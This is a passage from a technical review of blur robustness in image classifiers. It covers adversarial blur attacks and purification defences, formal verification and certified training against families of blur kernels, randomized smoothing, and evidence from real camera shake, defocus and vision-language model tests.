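The second row is also one of the few measurements of how much training on worst-case blur lowers clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell by 5.7 points on traffic signs and 18.4 on CIFAR-10, while robust accuracy rose by 4.3 and 10.5 points. These losses are much larger than the 0.6 points in Wong and Kolter's experiment. The mixture may be one reason, since training only on blurred pictures also did great harm in Raj and Gandhi's tests.

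The attack in these tests starts from a uniform square blur kernel and may change each weight by up to 0.025. This stated limit doesn't keep the sum of the weights at 1. It also allows negative weights in ImageNet's 15-by-15 kernel, where each weight starts at only 0.0044, but not in the 5-by-5 kernel, where each starts at 0.04. Unless the code enforces further rules, the ImageNet attack can brighten, darken or sharpen a picture as well as blur it, which may be why every defence did badly.

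### When the attack kernel is larger

A defence that estimates a 5-by-5 kernel can represent any 3-by-3 blur by setting the outer weights to zero. On traffic signs, NAPPure's robust accuracy with a 5-by-5 kernel was 91.8% against 3-by-3 attacks and 86.9% against 5-by-5 attacks. Some of that difference may reflect the milder blur of the 3-by-3 attacks, but Nan and colleagues give no undefended accuracy for those attacks to check this against.

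They state that the defence remains effective as long as the attack kernel is no larger than its own, but report no result for a larger one. A 5-by-5 kernel generally can't reproduce a 7-by-7 blur, so the third penalty would favour an estimated "sharp" picture that is still partly blurred. Robust accuracy should then fall by an unknown amount. A larger defence kernel removes this mismatch but has more weights to estimate (225 at 15 by 15, compared with 25 at 5 by 5), so more combinations of kernel and sharp picture fit the same input.

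### Can an attacker optimize through NAPPure?

Nan and colleagues say that they generated white-box attacks against each defence, but they don't explain how they passed the gradient through NAPPure's 500 steps. This matters because each step is itself a gradient update. An attacker has to differentiate those updates to find out how a small change in the attack kernel affects the final picture, which requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. The random noise in each step also makes the result vary between runs, so the attacker needs to average over several.

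*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) studied purifiers that optimize the picture in a similar way to NAPPure to remove additive noise, and found that attacks with improperly computed gradients can make these defences look much more robust than they are. *PurSAMERE* (2026) cites tests in which purifiers that use randomness lost most of their robust accuracy under strong white-box attacks. NAPPure's 86.9% is therefore best read as an upper limit until someone repeats the test with the full gradient.

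A tester can also check the result without gradients. The face-restoration study used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which tries a random change to all of the attack's settings at once, tries the opposite change, and moves towards whichever gives the worse result. This is practical for a kernel with 25 weights. For straight smears, testing the 84 combinations of length and angle from the earlier example would be enough, although running 500 purification steps for each kernel takes 42,000 steps per picture.

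Running time is also a problem for the defender, especially in video. *Learning Motion Blur Robust Vision Transformers for Real-Time UAV Tracking* (2024) discusses ABDNet, a drone tracker with a built-in deblurring component that its designers trained on pictures from a blur generator. The paper describes such designs as too complex and slow for real-time use on a drone. Its method instead trains a tracker to extract the same features from blurred and sharp pictures.

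## Proving that a classifier withstands a family of blurs

A search that finds no harmful blur may have missed one. Verification instead tries to prove that no blur in a given set changes the model's answer. For a single blur kernel of varying strength, a verifier can prove or disprove this for every test picture, even on a network with 11.7 million parameters. When the kernel's weights can vary freely, verifiers leave more pictures undecided, and some of the failures they find may be pictures that no camera would produce.

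For each picture, a verifier proves that the classifier's answer stays the same across the whole set of blurs, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. If it proves 60 of 100 pictures safe, finds counterexamples for 25 and leaves 15 undecided, robust accuracy lies between 60% and 75%. The lower figure is the certified accuracy. An attack that found the same 25 failures would give only the upper figure. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy next to accuracy under a strong noise attack.

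### How a verifier uses bounds

Most verifiers follow ranges of values through the network. They start with the range each input can take, work out a range for every neuron in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the class scores. If the bottom of the true class's range is above the top of every other class's range, the proof is complete.

The simplest version is interval bound propagation, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives its rule for the first layer. If W holds the layer's weights and each input can differ from its original value x₀ by up to ε, a neuron's range is centred on W · x₀, and the range's size depends on |W| · ε. The absolute values in |W| account for every input moving in its most harmful direction at once.

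Interval arithmetic can make the ranges much too wide. Suppose the true class leads its nearest rival by 0.6 + a − b, where the neurons a and b both equal the blur strength z. The lead is then 0.6 at every strength. But interval arithmetic uses only the fact that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the lead is 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4, and the proof fails.

Splitting the range of z solves the problem. Between 0 and 0.5, the lower bound on the lead is 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.1. Between 0.5 and 1, it is 0.6 + 0.5 − 1, again 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the lead is positive over the whole range. Splitting takes little computation when there is one variable, but a colour picture from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would make 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for pixel noise therefore usually split the ranges of individual neurons instead.

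### Letting every pixel vary on its own

Brückner and Lomuscio compared their method with one from 2022 that tries to cover every blur kernel of a given size at once. The older method finds the darkest and brightest values in each pixel's neighbourhood and lets the pixel take any value in between, so a successful proof covers every kernel with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A pixel can reach either limit, because a kernel with a single weight of 1 can copy the darkest or brightest neighbour.

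Because the pixels vary independently, the set includes images that no blur of this kind could produce. On the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, a five-pixel neighbourhood lets each of the four middle pixels take any value from 0 to 1. The set therefore includes the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which has a new white stripe and a new black one. A blur could not create these stripes, because the original row never gets darker from left to right and applying the same non-negative kernel everywhere preserves that order.

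With three-by-three kernels, the 2022 method had proved between 0% and 30% of cases on small classifiers. Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented it and ran it on 197 cases from four groups of networks. At the same kernel size, it proved none, found 196 counterexamples and left one undecided. Many of these counterexamples may be impossible pictures like the striped row, so they don't show that the networks fail on blur, and the true robust accuracy could be far above zero.

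### One variable for the whole blur

Brückner and Lomuscio avoid impossible pictures by using the one-setting kernel introduced earlier, which turns a sharp picture x into x + z · d, where d is the difference between the fully blurred picture and the sharp one. The first layer of the network, with weights W and biases b, then computes

W · (x + z · d) + b = (W · x + b) + z · (W · d).

The method puts an extra layer in front of the network that takes the number z and outputs the blurred picture. The layer's weights are d and its biases are x, so it must be set again for every picture. The extended network's only input is z, and a standard verifier can check it without special code for blur.

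The gain is clear for a neuron that measures the mean brightness of the eight-pixel row. For a five-pixel smear, d is 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0. These changes cancel, so the neuron stays at 0.5 for every z. Under the older method, the four free pixels let the same neuron range from 0.25 to 0.75, and later layers have to allow for that whole range.

Brückner and Lomuscio used a verifier called Venus, which can describe neurons with formulas in z as well as with plain ranges. The formulas can preserve dependences like the one between a and b above. They become approximate where a neuron switches on or off, but splitting the range of z makes them tighter.

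### How much of the blur family they could prove

The largest network in their tests was a ResNet18 that they trained on CIFAR-10. They chose 50 pictures that it classified correctly and let the strength vary from 0 to an upper limit. The table gives the share of pictures for which Venus proved that no strength from 0 to 1 changes the answer. The angles refer to straight motion blur.

| Kernel size | Box blur | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | Sharpening |
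|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 84% | 80% | 84% | 70% | 92% |
| 5 | 44% | 60% | 52% | 68% | 46% | 86% |
| 7 | 28% | 48% | 42% | 42% | 38% | 80% |
| 9 | 20% | 38% | 34% | 34% | 42% | 80% |

Venus found a counterexample for every picture it could not prove robust, and no case reached the 30-minute time limit. The percentages are therefore exact robust accuracies for these kernels on these 50 pictures, which an attack can't normally provide. Robust accuracy over the whole test set would also have to count the sharp pictures that the network gets wrong.

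Nine pixels is more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, so some of the failures in the last row may be on pictures that people couldn't recognize either. With nine-pixel motion blur, Venus proved that the network withstood the blur on 90% to 92% of pictures for strengths up to 0.2, 68% to 80% up to 0.6, and 34% to 42% up to 1. But even a three-pixel kernel at strengths up to 0.2 had counterexamples for three or four of the 50 pictures, so the network must already have been close to changing its answer on those pictures.

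At 135°, the share rises from 38% to 42% as the blur lengthens from seven to nine pixels. This is possible because lowering the strength of a nine-pixel blur never produces a seven-pixel blur.

Direction mattered more for three small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Across 45 cases with a nine-pixel kernel at full strength, Venus proved 36 for vertical blur, 26 for horizontal blur, 16 at 45° and 13 at 135°. Part of the difference comes from length, because nine pixels along a diagonal cover √2 times the distance of nine pixels along a row. Handwriting may explain some of the rest, since many strokes are upright or lean to the right, and blur along a stroke changes it less than blur across it. That would also fit the five-pixel results, where Venus proved 41 cases at 45° but only 31 at 135°, although both blurs are equally long.

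A proof takes much longer than running the classifier. For ResNet18, each set of 50 pictures took about 3,700 to 15,000 seconds, or 75 to 300 seconds per picture. When a blur has only one setting, testing a thousand evenly spaced strengths would be much faster and would probably find nearly all of the same failures. The proof also rules out failures between the tested strengths. That may be a small gain for a one-setting blur, but it grows with the number of settings, because a grid of tests then leaves more and larger gaps.

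### Covering every smear length

Brückner and Lomuscio always start the blend from the unblurred picture, so each run covers one length of motion blur at varying strength. The same algebra can cover a range of lengths if the blend starts from a picture with a shorter blur.

Consider a horizontal smear at constant speed whose length L lies between 5 and 7 pixels. It gives a weight of 1/L to each of the five middle pixels and shares the rest equally between the two end pixels, which get (1 − 5/L)/2 each. Now blend the five-pixel kernel K₅ with the seven-pixel kernel K₇:

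K(z) = (1 − z) · K₅ + z · K₇.

The middle weights are (1 − z)/5 + z/7 = 1/5 − 2z/35, and the end weights are z/7. A constant-speed smear L pixels long has middle weights of 1/L, and choosing L to match the blend's middle weights makes the end weights match too. The blend is therefore exactly a constant-speed smear of intermediate length. At z = 7/12, for example, the middle weights are 1/6 and the end weights are 1/12, which are the weights of a smear six pixels long.

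Seven runs, from 1 to 3 pixels, from 3 to 5 and so on up to 15, would then cover every horizontal smear from one pixel (the sharp picture) to 15. These runs match real camera blur better than laying a sharp copy over a smeared one, and each still has only one variable.

Blending does not cover changes in angle, because a horizontal line blended with a diagonal one produces two crossing lines, not a line at an angle in between. Seven runs at each of twelve angles would make 84 runs per picture. At the speeds measured for ResNet18, these would take about two to seven hours and still leave out the angles between those twelve.

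### Freeing the weights and adding noise

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, tried to cover those missing angles with a tool called VeriDou. It gives each chosen position in the kernel its own variable:

K = identity + Σ z(i, j) · U(i, j),

where U(i, j) has a 1 at position (i, j) and zeros elsewhere. To cover motion blur from 0° to 45° with a five-by-five kernel, VeriDou frees every position that the line would cross as it turns. The blurred picture is still a linear function of the variables, so a layer in front of the network can again produce it.

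VeriDou also lets each pixel change by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 of 255 brightness steps. This noise can cover all pixels or half of them. Each affected pixel adds a variable, so the verifier loses the advantage of having only a few inputs.

Duong and colleagues tested five groups of networks with 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters. They used three verifiers, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The table shows the results of one verifier, αβ-CROWN, for 300 cases of motion blur at 0°. The last column combines all three verifiers by taking the highest number of proofs and the highest number of counterexamples, assuming all three ran on the same cases.

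| Allowed changes | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strength setting | 169 | 73 | 58 | 61–76% |
| Free kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 | 45–60% |
| Free weights, noise on half of the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 | 27–46% |
| Free weights, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 | 19–31% |

The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* gives a robust accuracy of 56.3% for the first row and 16.7% for the last, counting every undecided case as a failure. The ranges in the table show that robust accuracy does drop, by somewhere between 30 and 57 percentage points.

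A longer time limit would probably decide many of the undecided cases in the first row. Venus failed to decide 124 of the 300 cases within 30 seconds, but it had decided all of the MNIST and ResNet18 cases when Brückner and Lomuscio set the limit at 30 minutes.

More time may not be enough when many kernel entries can vary. In another experiment, Duong and colleagues varied a share of the entries in kernels that had no particular blur shape. In the first of three groups, αβ-CROWN left 87 of 300 cases undecided when 20% of the entries could vary. When all of them could vary, it left 168 undecided and found fewer proofs and fewer counterexamples.

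### Which counterexamples could a camera produce?

VeriDou's definition doesn't require the kernel's weights to sum to 1. In the example for angles from 0° to 45°, eleven entries can each take any value from 0 to 1/5. If VeriDou adds them to the identity, as the definition states, the total weight lies between 1 and 3.2. A uniform grey patch with value 0.3 could then become 0.96, which is nearly white. Every kernel in this set except the identity brightens the picture, so none of them is a pure blur.

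A camera could produce some of these pictures with a longer exposure. The first part of the exposure, when nothing moves, would record the sharp copy, and movement afterwards would add the extra light. The photograph would be overexposed, so a classifier that failed on it might be failing because of the brightness. Duong and colleagues also describe kernel spaces with other ranges for the variables, so the size of the effect in their experiments depends on which ranges they used.

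A small change to the definition would preserve brightness. Setting the central weight to 1 minus the sum of the others keeps the total at 1 and the kernel linear in the remaining variables. Limits on those variables can keep the central weight nonnegative. The verifier would then have one fewer variable, and its counterexamples would no longer depend on brightening the whole picture.

Even if every kernel kept the brightness constant, some would not be motion blurs, because weights scattered over positions between 0° and 45° need not follow any path. Duong and colleagues interpret the additional failures in their tests of angle ranges as evidence that blur at intermediate angles is harmful. For angles from 0° to 30°, αβ-CROWN found 136 counterexamples with free weights and 48 with a few fixed angles. But free weights also raised the number from 73 to 120 at 0° alone, where no intermediate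 angle was involved, so the extra freedom could explain much of the increase. Testing a straight smear at 7° or 22° would show directly whether such angles cause failures.

A camera is even less likely to produce the worst-case noise. A sensor in dim light may well produce noise of about ten brightness steps, but that noise is random, while verification uses the worst value for every pixel. A network can fail under the worst noise pattern and still classify nearly every noisy photograph correctly. Blur has far fewer settings, so a harmful combination is much more likely to occur by chance.

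The comparison with noise alone may also be uneven, because the combined test seems to have allowed four times as much noise. Duong and colleagues report counterexamples for 0% to 20% of cases under noise alone, and for 24% to 99% under noise and blur together. The noise-only figures match those in their ablation study for noise of 0.01, whereas the combined test allowed 0.04. On the CIFAR-100 networks, noise of 0.01 alone produced no counterexamples, and adding kernel variables of 0.1 raised the share to 85%, so the kernel clearly matters there. Noise of 0.04 alone could still account for a large part of the combined failures, because undefended networks usually fail under adversarial noise of that size.

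Duong and colleagues checked that the counterexamples resembled the original pictures, and structural similarity was generally about 0.8. That check can't show whether a camera could have taken the counterexamples, since a slightly brightened copy of a photograph also scores high.

A tester could sort the counterexamples by removing the noise, rescaling the kernel so that its weights add up to 1, and running the classifier again. If it now classifies the image correctly, the failure depended on noise or brightness. If it still fails, the failure is evidence of a problem with motion blur only if the kernel's weights lie on a connected path and change gradually along it.

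### Training a network for the proof

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds to train the network. Adversarial blur training minimizes the loss on the worst blur that a search finds, which may be lower than the true worst loss. Certified training, in its basic form, minimizes an upper bound on the loss over the whole set of blurs, such as the bound from interval bound propagation. If this bound becomes low enough, the network is robust to every blur in the set, including any that a search would miss.

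Certified training tends to lower clean accuracy more than adversarial training does, because it penalizes the network for loose bounds as well as for real failures. In the earlier example, the true class always led by 0.6, but the bound was −0.4. Certified training would penalize the network for that bound and shrink or rearrange its weights, even though no blur fooled it. Many methods therefore combine certified and adversarial training. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* combines certified training with distillation from a teacher network to a student. Its experiments test seven-layer networks against pixel noise on small images.

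Situational Intelligence's *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) applies certified training to kernel-based changes, including motion blur from camera shake in a running vision system. Blur should suit the method better than noise does, because when a single variable sets the blur's strength, the bounds on the first layer's weighted sums are exact and only the later layers loosen the bounds.

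That advantage also makes adversarial training a stronger competitor. Venus settled all 50 pictures for Brückner and Lomuscio's ResNet18 without certified training. An engineer could train a network on the worst strength from a simple grid, verify it afterwards, and perhaps lose less clean accuracy than with certified training. A fair comparison would require training the same network both ways on the same kernels, verifying both versions with the same tool, and reporting their accuracy on sharp pictures. Certified training would be more useful for kernels with many free weights, where a search covers the set poorly and a verifier often runs out of time on ordinary networks.

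### A vote over random amounts of blur

Randomized smoothing can give a guarantee for Gaussian blur without following ranges through the network. It turns any classifier into a new one that classifies many randomly changed copies of its input and gives the most frequent answer. It works well here because a Gaussian blur with variance t₁ followed by one with variance t₂ is the same as a single Gaussian blur with variance t₁ + t₂.

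The smoothed classifier adds a random amount of blur T, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean m, so small amounts are the most common. When the sharp picture is blurred by T, the original classifier gives its most common answer, A, with probability p_A and its next most common answer with probability p_B. If an attacker first blurs the picture by t, the total blur is t + T. Because T is exponential, t + T has the same distribution as T with all draws below t discarded.

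The probability of a draw above t is exp(−t/m). At worst, every draw below t had given the answer A, and losing those draws costs A a probability of 1 − exp(−t/m). The rival loses nothing. Answer A therefore still wins if

p_A − (1 − exp(−t/m)) > p_B,

which is the same as

t < m · ln( 1 / (1 − p_A + p_B) ).

With m = 4, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 4 · ln 5, or about 6.4, so no Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 2.5 pixels can change the answer. The proof works for a network of any size because it depends only on the network's answers. In practice the tester estimates the probabilities from random draws, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

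The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which blurs every picture it receives, including sharp ones. A larger m extends the guarantee but removes more detail, which can lower clean accuracy. The original classifier also has to run many times for each picture.

The argument doesn't apply directly to motion blur or to the disk model of defocus. Applying a uniform five-pixel motion blur twice produces a nine-pixel kernel whose weights peak in the middle, which isn't a uniform kernel of any length. Two disks don't combine into another disk either. Even for Gaussian blur, the addition rule is exact only if no pixel values are rounded and the image's border isn't cropped between the two blurs.

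### Limits of the proofs

These verification experiments use small pictures. MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures are 28 and 32 pixels wide, and the largest input in VeriDou's tests has 9,408 values, the size of a colour picture 56 pixels square. Brückner and Lomuscio found that kernel size and strength affected verification much more than network size did, so their method may work on larger networks too, but their results don't show how it would perform on ImageNet photographs.

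Both methods apply one kernel to the whole picture, so their proofs don't cover separately moving objects or blur that varies with depth. The algebra would allow more than that. A tester could blur the object and the background separately, compute the difference that each makes to the sharp picture, and let two variables control the two strengths:

x′ = x + z₁ · d₁ + z₂ · d₂.

Two variables are still few enough for a verifier to split their ranges into smaller pieces. The proof would cover only blends of the sharp picture with the chosen blurs, and how realistic the edges looked would depend on the program that produced them. Varying the focus of a lens is harder, because the picture doesn't change linearly with the radius of the defocus disk.

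A one-variable proof also doesn't cover rounding. A camera stores brightness in whole steps, so the saved picture can differ from the computed blur by up to half a step, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. VeriDou's noise term could cover this difference with a limit of 0.002, one twentieth of the limit in its experiments. A limit that small should produce far fewer counterexamples that depend on noise.

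Each proof also starts from a known sharp picture, but a classifier in use receives only the blurred frame. Proofs on a test set therefore estimate how often a classifier withstands the chosen blurs, without guaranteeing its answer on a new photograph. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. For blur, a useful certificate would at least list the kernel shapes, lengths and angles it covers, the share of undecided pictures, and the same network's clean accuracy.

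## Testing on real camera shake and focus errors

No published study seems to have trained a model on adversarial blur and then tested it on photographs blurred by a camera, so the evidence on whether such training helps with real blur is indirect. Some experiments show how training on adversarial blur affects accuracy on random synthetic blur, and others show how well results on synthetic blur carry over to real blur.

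There is little evidence on whether adversarial training helps with random synthetic blur more than random augmentation does. Training on ABBA's pictures reduced errors on ImageNet-C's motion blur, but Guo and colleagues had no random-blur control. Wong and Kolter's experiment had one, and the adversarial search barely changed accuracy on ordinary corruptions. Adversarial training may therefore be no better than random augmentation for this kind of blur. There is more evidence on whether gains on synthetic blur carry over to real blur, though most of it dates from before 2025.

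### Photographs that people called blurry

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes and compared models' errors on them with the models' errors on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs. One of the methods they tested, AugMix, trains on mixtures of altered copies of each picture.

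| Model | Average error on synthetic blur | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on more pictures | 59% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 with both | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on adversarial noise | 74% | 71.6% |

Every method that reduced errors on synthetic blur also reduced them on the real photographs, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as support for synthetic benchmarks. But the gains on real blur were much smaller. AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced error by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur. In a linear fit to all their models except the one trained on adversarial noise, error on real blur falls by about a third of a point for each point it falls on synthetic blur.

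One reason may be that blur did not cause all of the errors. Some photographs may be hard to classify because of poor framing or dim light, and better handling of blur would not help with those. The photographs have no sharp counterparts, so the test cannot separate these errors from the ones blur caused. With 1,000 pictures, each error rate is also uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the test cannot rank the four models with error rates between 54% and 55%.

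Training on adversarial noise raised the error on real blur by 13 points. The model trained this way also misclassified 46.2% of sharp ImageNet pictures, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary model, so it was worse in general. Adversarial training is therefore no reason to expect a model to handle camera shake.

AugMix and DeepAugment leave out the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so none of these models trained on its blurs. The experiment supports using ImageNet-C's blur scores to compare models, but it doesn't test whether training on synthetic blur helps with real blur. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for models that label every pixel of a street scene. Their mean class accuracies on synthetic and real corruptions correlated at 0.78 to 0.86, but the real pictures show bad weather and darkness rather than blur.

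### Training on simulated hand shake

The best evidence that blur training carries over to real camera shake comes from object detection. In *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, Sayed and Brostow simulated the path of an unsteady camera. The camera starts with a random velocity. At each step it gets a random push and a pull back towards its starting point, and occasionally a sudden jerk. Cutting the path short imitates a shorter exposure. They made 180,000 blur kernels from these paths, ranging from nearly straight smears to tangled scribbles, and used them to blur training pictures for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector.

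They then tested the detector on three collections that pair sharp and blurred pictures. RealBlur contains real blur. Two cameras with linked shutters took each pair, one with a long exposure and the other with a short one. The blurred pictures in GoPro and REDS are averages of video frames. The table gives mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, with the score on sharp pictures first.

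| Detector | RealBlur | GoPro | REDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur in training | 42.4 / 29.0 | 35.9 / 19.6 | 42.0 / 24.4 |
| 90% of training pictures blurred, all exposures | 40.9 / 35.6 | 32.4 / 26.5 | 37.0 / 29.2 |
| Trained on sharp pictures and short exposures | 42.9 / 35.2 | 34.8 / 26.9 | 40.1 / 31.5 |
| AugMix, no blur in training | 43.9 / 29.6 | 33.7 / 19.1 | 43.4 / 23.5 |
| No blur in training, deblurring first | 31.5 / 28.8 | 10.6 / 2.2 | 40.6 / 31.8 |

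On RealBlur, the ordinary detector scored 13.4 points lower on blurred pictures than on sharp ones. Training on the full range of synthetic blur raised its blurred score by 6.6 points, about half the gap, but lowered its sharp score by 1.5. Training only on short exposures raised the blurred score nearly as much and did not lower the sharp score. On GoPro and REDS, the short-exposure detector lost 1 to 2 points on sharp pictures, while the one trained on all exposures lost 3 to 5. These results suggest that training on mild random blur is better than training on the heaviest blur available.

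AugMix hardly helped on blurred pictures here, so the gain came from training on blur rather than from more varied training pictures. Deblurring pictures before classifying them did not help on RealBlur and lowered the score on sharp pictures by 11 points. The GoPro result for deblurring is suspiciously low, given that the deblurring network comes from the paper that introduced that dataset.

These tests use a stronger detector's predictions on the sharp pictures as the correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with that detector, including its mistakes. Sayed and Brostow also did not train a detector on straight smears for comparison, so it is unclear whether the realistic paths helped or whether ImageNet-C's simpler blur would have worked as well.

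Training on one type of blur may not help with another. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports that training on either synthetic defocus or synthetic camera shake improved accuracy on the other, but that training on defocus helped little with blur from straight-line motion. An engineer worried about both focus errors and moving objects should therefore train and test on both kinds of blur.

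### Blur that depends on depth

ImageNet-C applies the same blur kernel to a whole picture, however far away the objects in it are. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) uses a depth value for each pixel to vary the blur with distance. To imitate a moving camera, their program turns the picture into a cloud of points in space and renders it from several positions along a path. It fills in surfaces that the original photograph didn't show, then averages the views. For defocus, it cuts the scene into layers by depth, blurs each according to its distance from the layer in focus, and recombines them.

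Kar and colleagues had few labelled photographs with real defocus, so they compared their simulated pictures with 200 that they refocused in Adobe After Effects, a commercial graphics program. Their test model estimated which way each surface in a scene faces. Its errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. The After Effects pictures are also simulated, though by a more expensive method, so the comparison doesn't include photographs taken out of focus.

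Kar and colleagues also trained a model on depth-aware corruptions. Error on the After Effects pictures was 7.84 with ordinary training, 6.50 with ImageNet-C's kinds of corruption and 4.94 with depth-aware corruptions added. On uncorrupted photographs, the average error in angle was 24.42, 23.67 and 24.65 in the same order. Adding depth-aware corruptions removed the small improvement from the simpler ones on this last test, although they warn that its results can vary a lot.

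In a more direct comparison on the same task, *Omnidata* (2021) reports that models trained only on depth-aware refocusing performed better on both refocused images and flat blur than models trained on flat blur.

The choice of synthetic blur can also change which model seems more robust. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) gives accuracies for the same models on ImageNet-C's motion blur and on depth-aware blur from sideways camera movement. ResNet-50 scored 47.6% on the first and 54.3% on the second, while SynCLR, trained on computer-generated pictures, scored 37.5% and 54.8%. A milder blur could explain why both models scored higher on the second test, but it doesn't readily explain why SynCLR caught up with ResNet-50.

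### Real defocus and imperfect lenses

*Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* reports that labelled pictures with real defocus are still hard to find. To work around this, the researchers used RealDOF, a collection of paired sharp and defocused photographs. They ran depth estimation and segmentation models on the sharp photographs and treated the outputs as the correct answers for the defocused ones.

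They then tested whether a deblurring network helped these models. When trained on SYNDOF, an older synthetic dataset, the network did not improve depth estimation and did poorly in segmentation. The same network improved both tasks when they trained it on real photographs or on their own simulation of a multi-element lens, and the simulation did slightly better than the real photographs in segmentation. Synthetic defocus can therefore prepare a network for real defocus, but its success depends heavily on how the blur is made.

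Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built OpticsBench from kernels for astigmatism, coma and other lens errors, computed from the Zernike polynomials described earlier. They matched the size of each kernel to one of ImageNet-C's defocus disks, so that differences in accuracy would mostly reflect the kernels' shape and colour fringes. Across 70 networks, accuracy under disk blur poorly predicted accuracy under the other kernels, and the ranking of the networks changed with the type of blur. Under the heaviest astigmatism, ResNet-50 lost almost 65 points of accuracy, compared with 52 for a version trained with DeepAugment.

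Training on the optical kernels raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt50, tested on 100 ImageNet classes, by 21.7 points on OpticsBench and 6.8 points on common corruptions. The 6.8-point gain is the better guide to what might carry over to other pictures, because OpticsBench uses the same kind of kernels as the training. Both tests are synthetic, and Müller and colleagues say the strongest blurs are larger than a real lens would produce across a whole image. Those blurs may still be relevant to small, distant objects such as pedestrians, who may take up only tens of pixels. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) extended the work to detectors.

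### Changing the settings of a real camera

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen and photographed them under different shutter speeds, apertures, sensitivities and room lighting. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs, but they probably contain little motion or defocus blur. If the camera and the picture on the screen stay still, an exposure of a quarter of a second makes the photograph brighter without smearing it. The screen is also flat, so there is no background for a wide aperture to blur.

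The dataset still shows that gains on a synthetic benchmark may not carry over to real photographs. When Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with AugMix, DeepAugment and simpler digital changes, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the fine-tuning pictures with real photographs from the test rig raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 55.8%, from 49.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, and barely changed accuracy on the original pictures (86.0%, compared with 85.8%).

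The fine-tuning used only about a thousand original pictures, so the 1.3-point drop is weak evidence against AugMix and DeepAugment. In a second experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with both methods and more pretraining data scored 61.4% on ImageNet-ES, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 50.2%. The result with real photographs suggests a useful experiment for blur, which is to include a small share of real blurred photographs in the training set.

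Adjusting the camera is another option. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries several camera settings and keeps the picture on which the classifier is most confident. They tested it on ImageNet-ES and on 192,000 new photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. For a shaky camera, a shorter exposure could prevent much of the blur but would make the picture darker or noisier. Their prints don't move either, so the effect of a shorter exposure on camera shake remains to be tested.

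### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compares how blur affects 14 of them with how it affects people who had named the object in grey photographs from 16 classes. Each model received 160 photographs at each level of blur. Blur lowered the accuracy of every model, and for seven of them, including the three main frontier models, it reduced accuracy as much as it did for people. No model tolerated more blur than people did.

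That is much better than the older classifiers did against ABBA, but the blur was synthetic and not chosen to fool the models.

How much blur seems to matter depends on the questions. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that synthetic defocus lowered the score of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older model, from 58.18 to 54.13 on a test of reading text in pictures, but its score on another benchmark rose slightly, from 66.02 to 66.19. Some questions need only the rough layout of a picture, and a model may guess the answers to others from their wording.

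*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model relies on the picture by increasing the blur step by step and recording whether the answer still matches the one given for the original. If the answer stays the same when almost nothing is visible, the model probably didn't need the picture. Anyone testing a vision-language model on blur should therefore also ask each question with a blank picture and report results separately for the questions the model still gets right.

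Other recent work also uses synthetic blur. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) includes motion, defocus and zoom blur at three severities. In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to identify how a picture has been degraded before it answers. They generated the degradations in their 11,000 training examples by computer, although they describe them as realistic. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), however, uses real photographs from ImageNet-ES and its printed successor, which have the limits described above.

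### What synthetic blur leaves out

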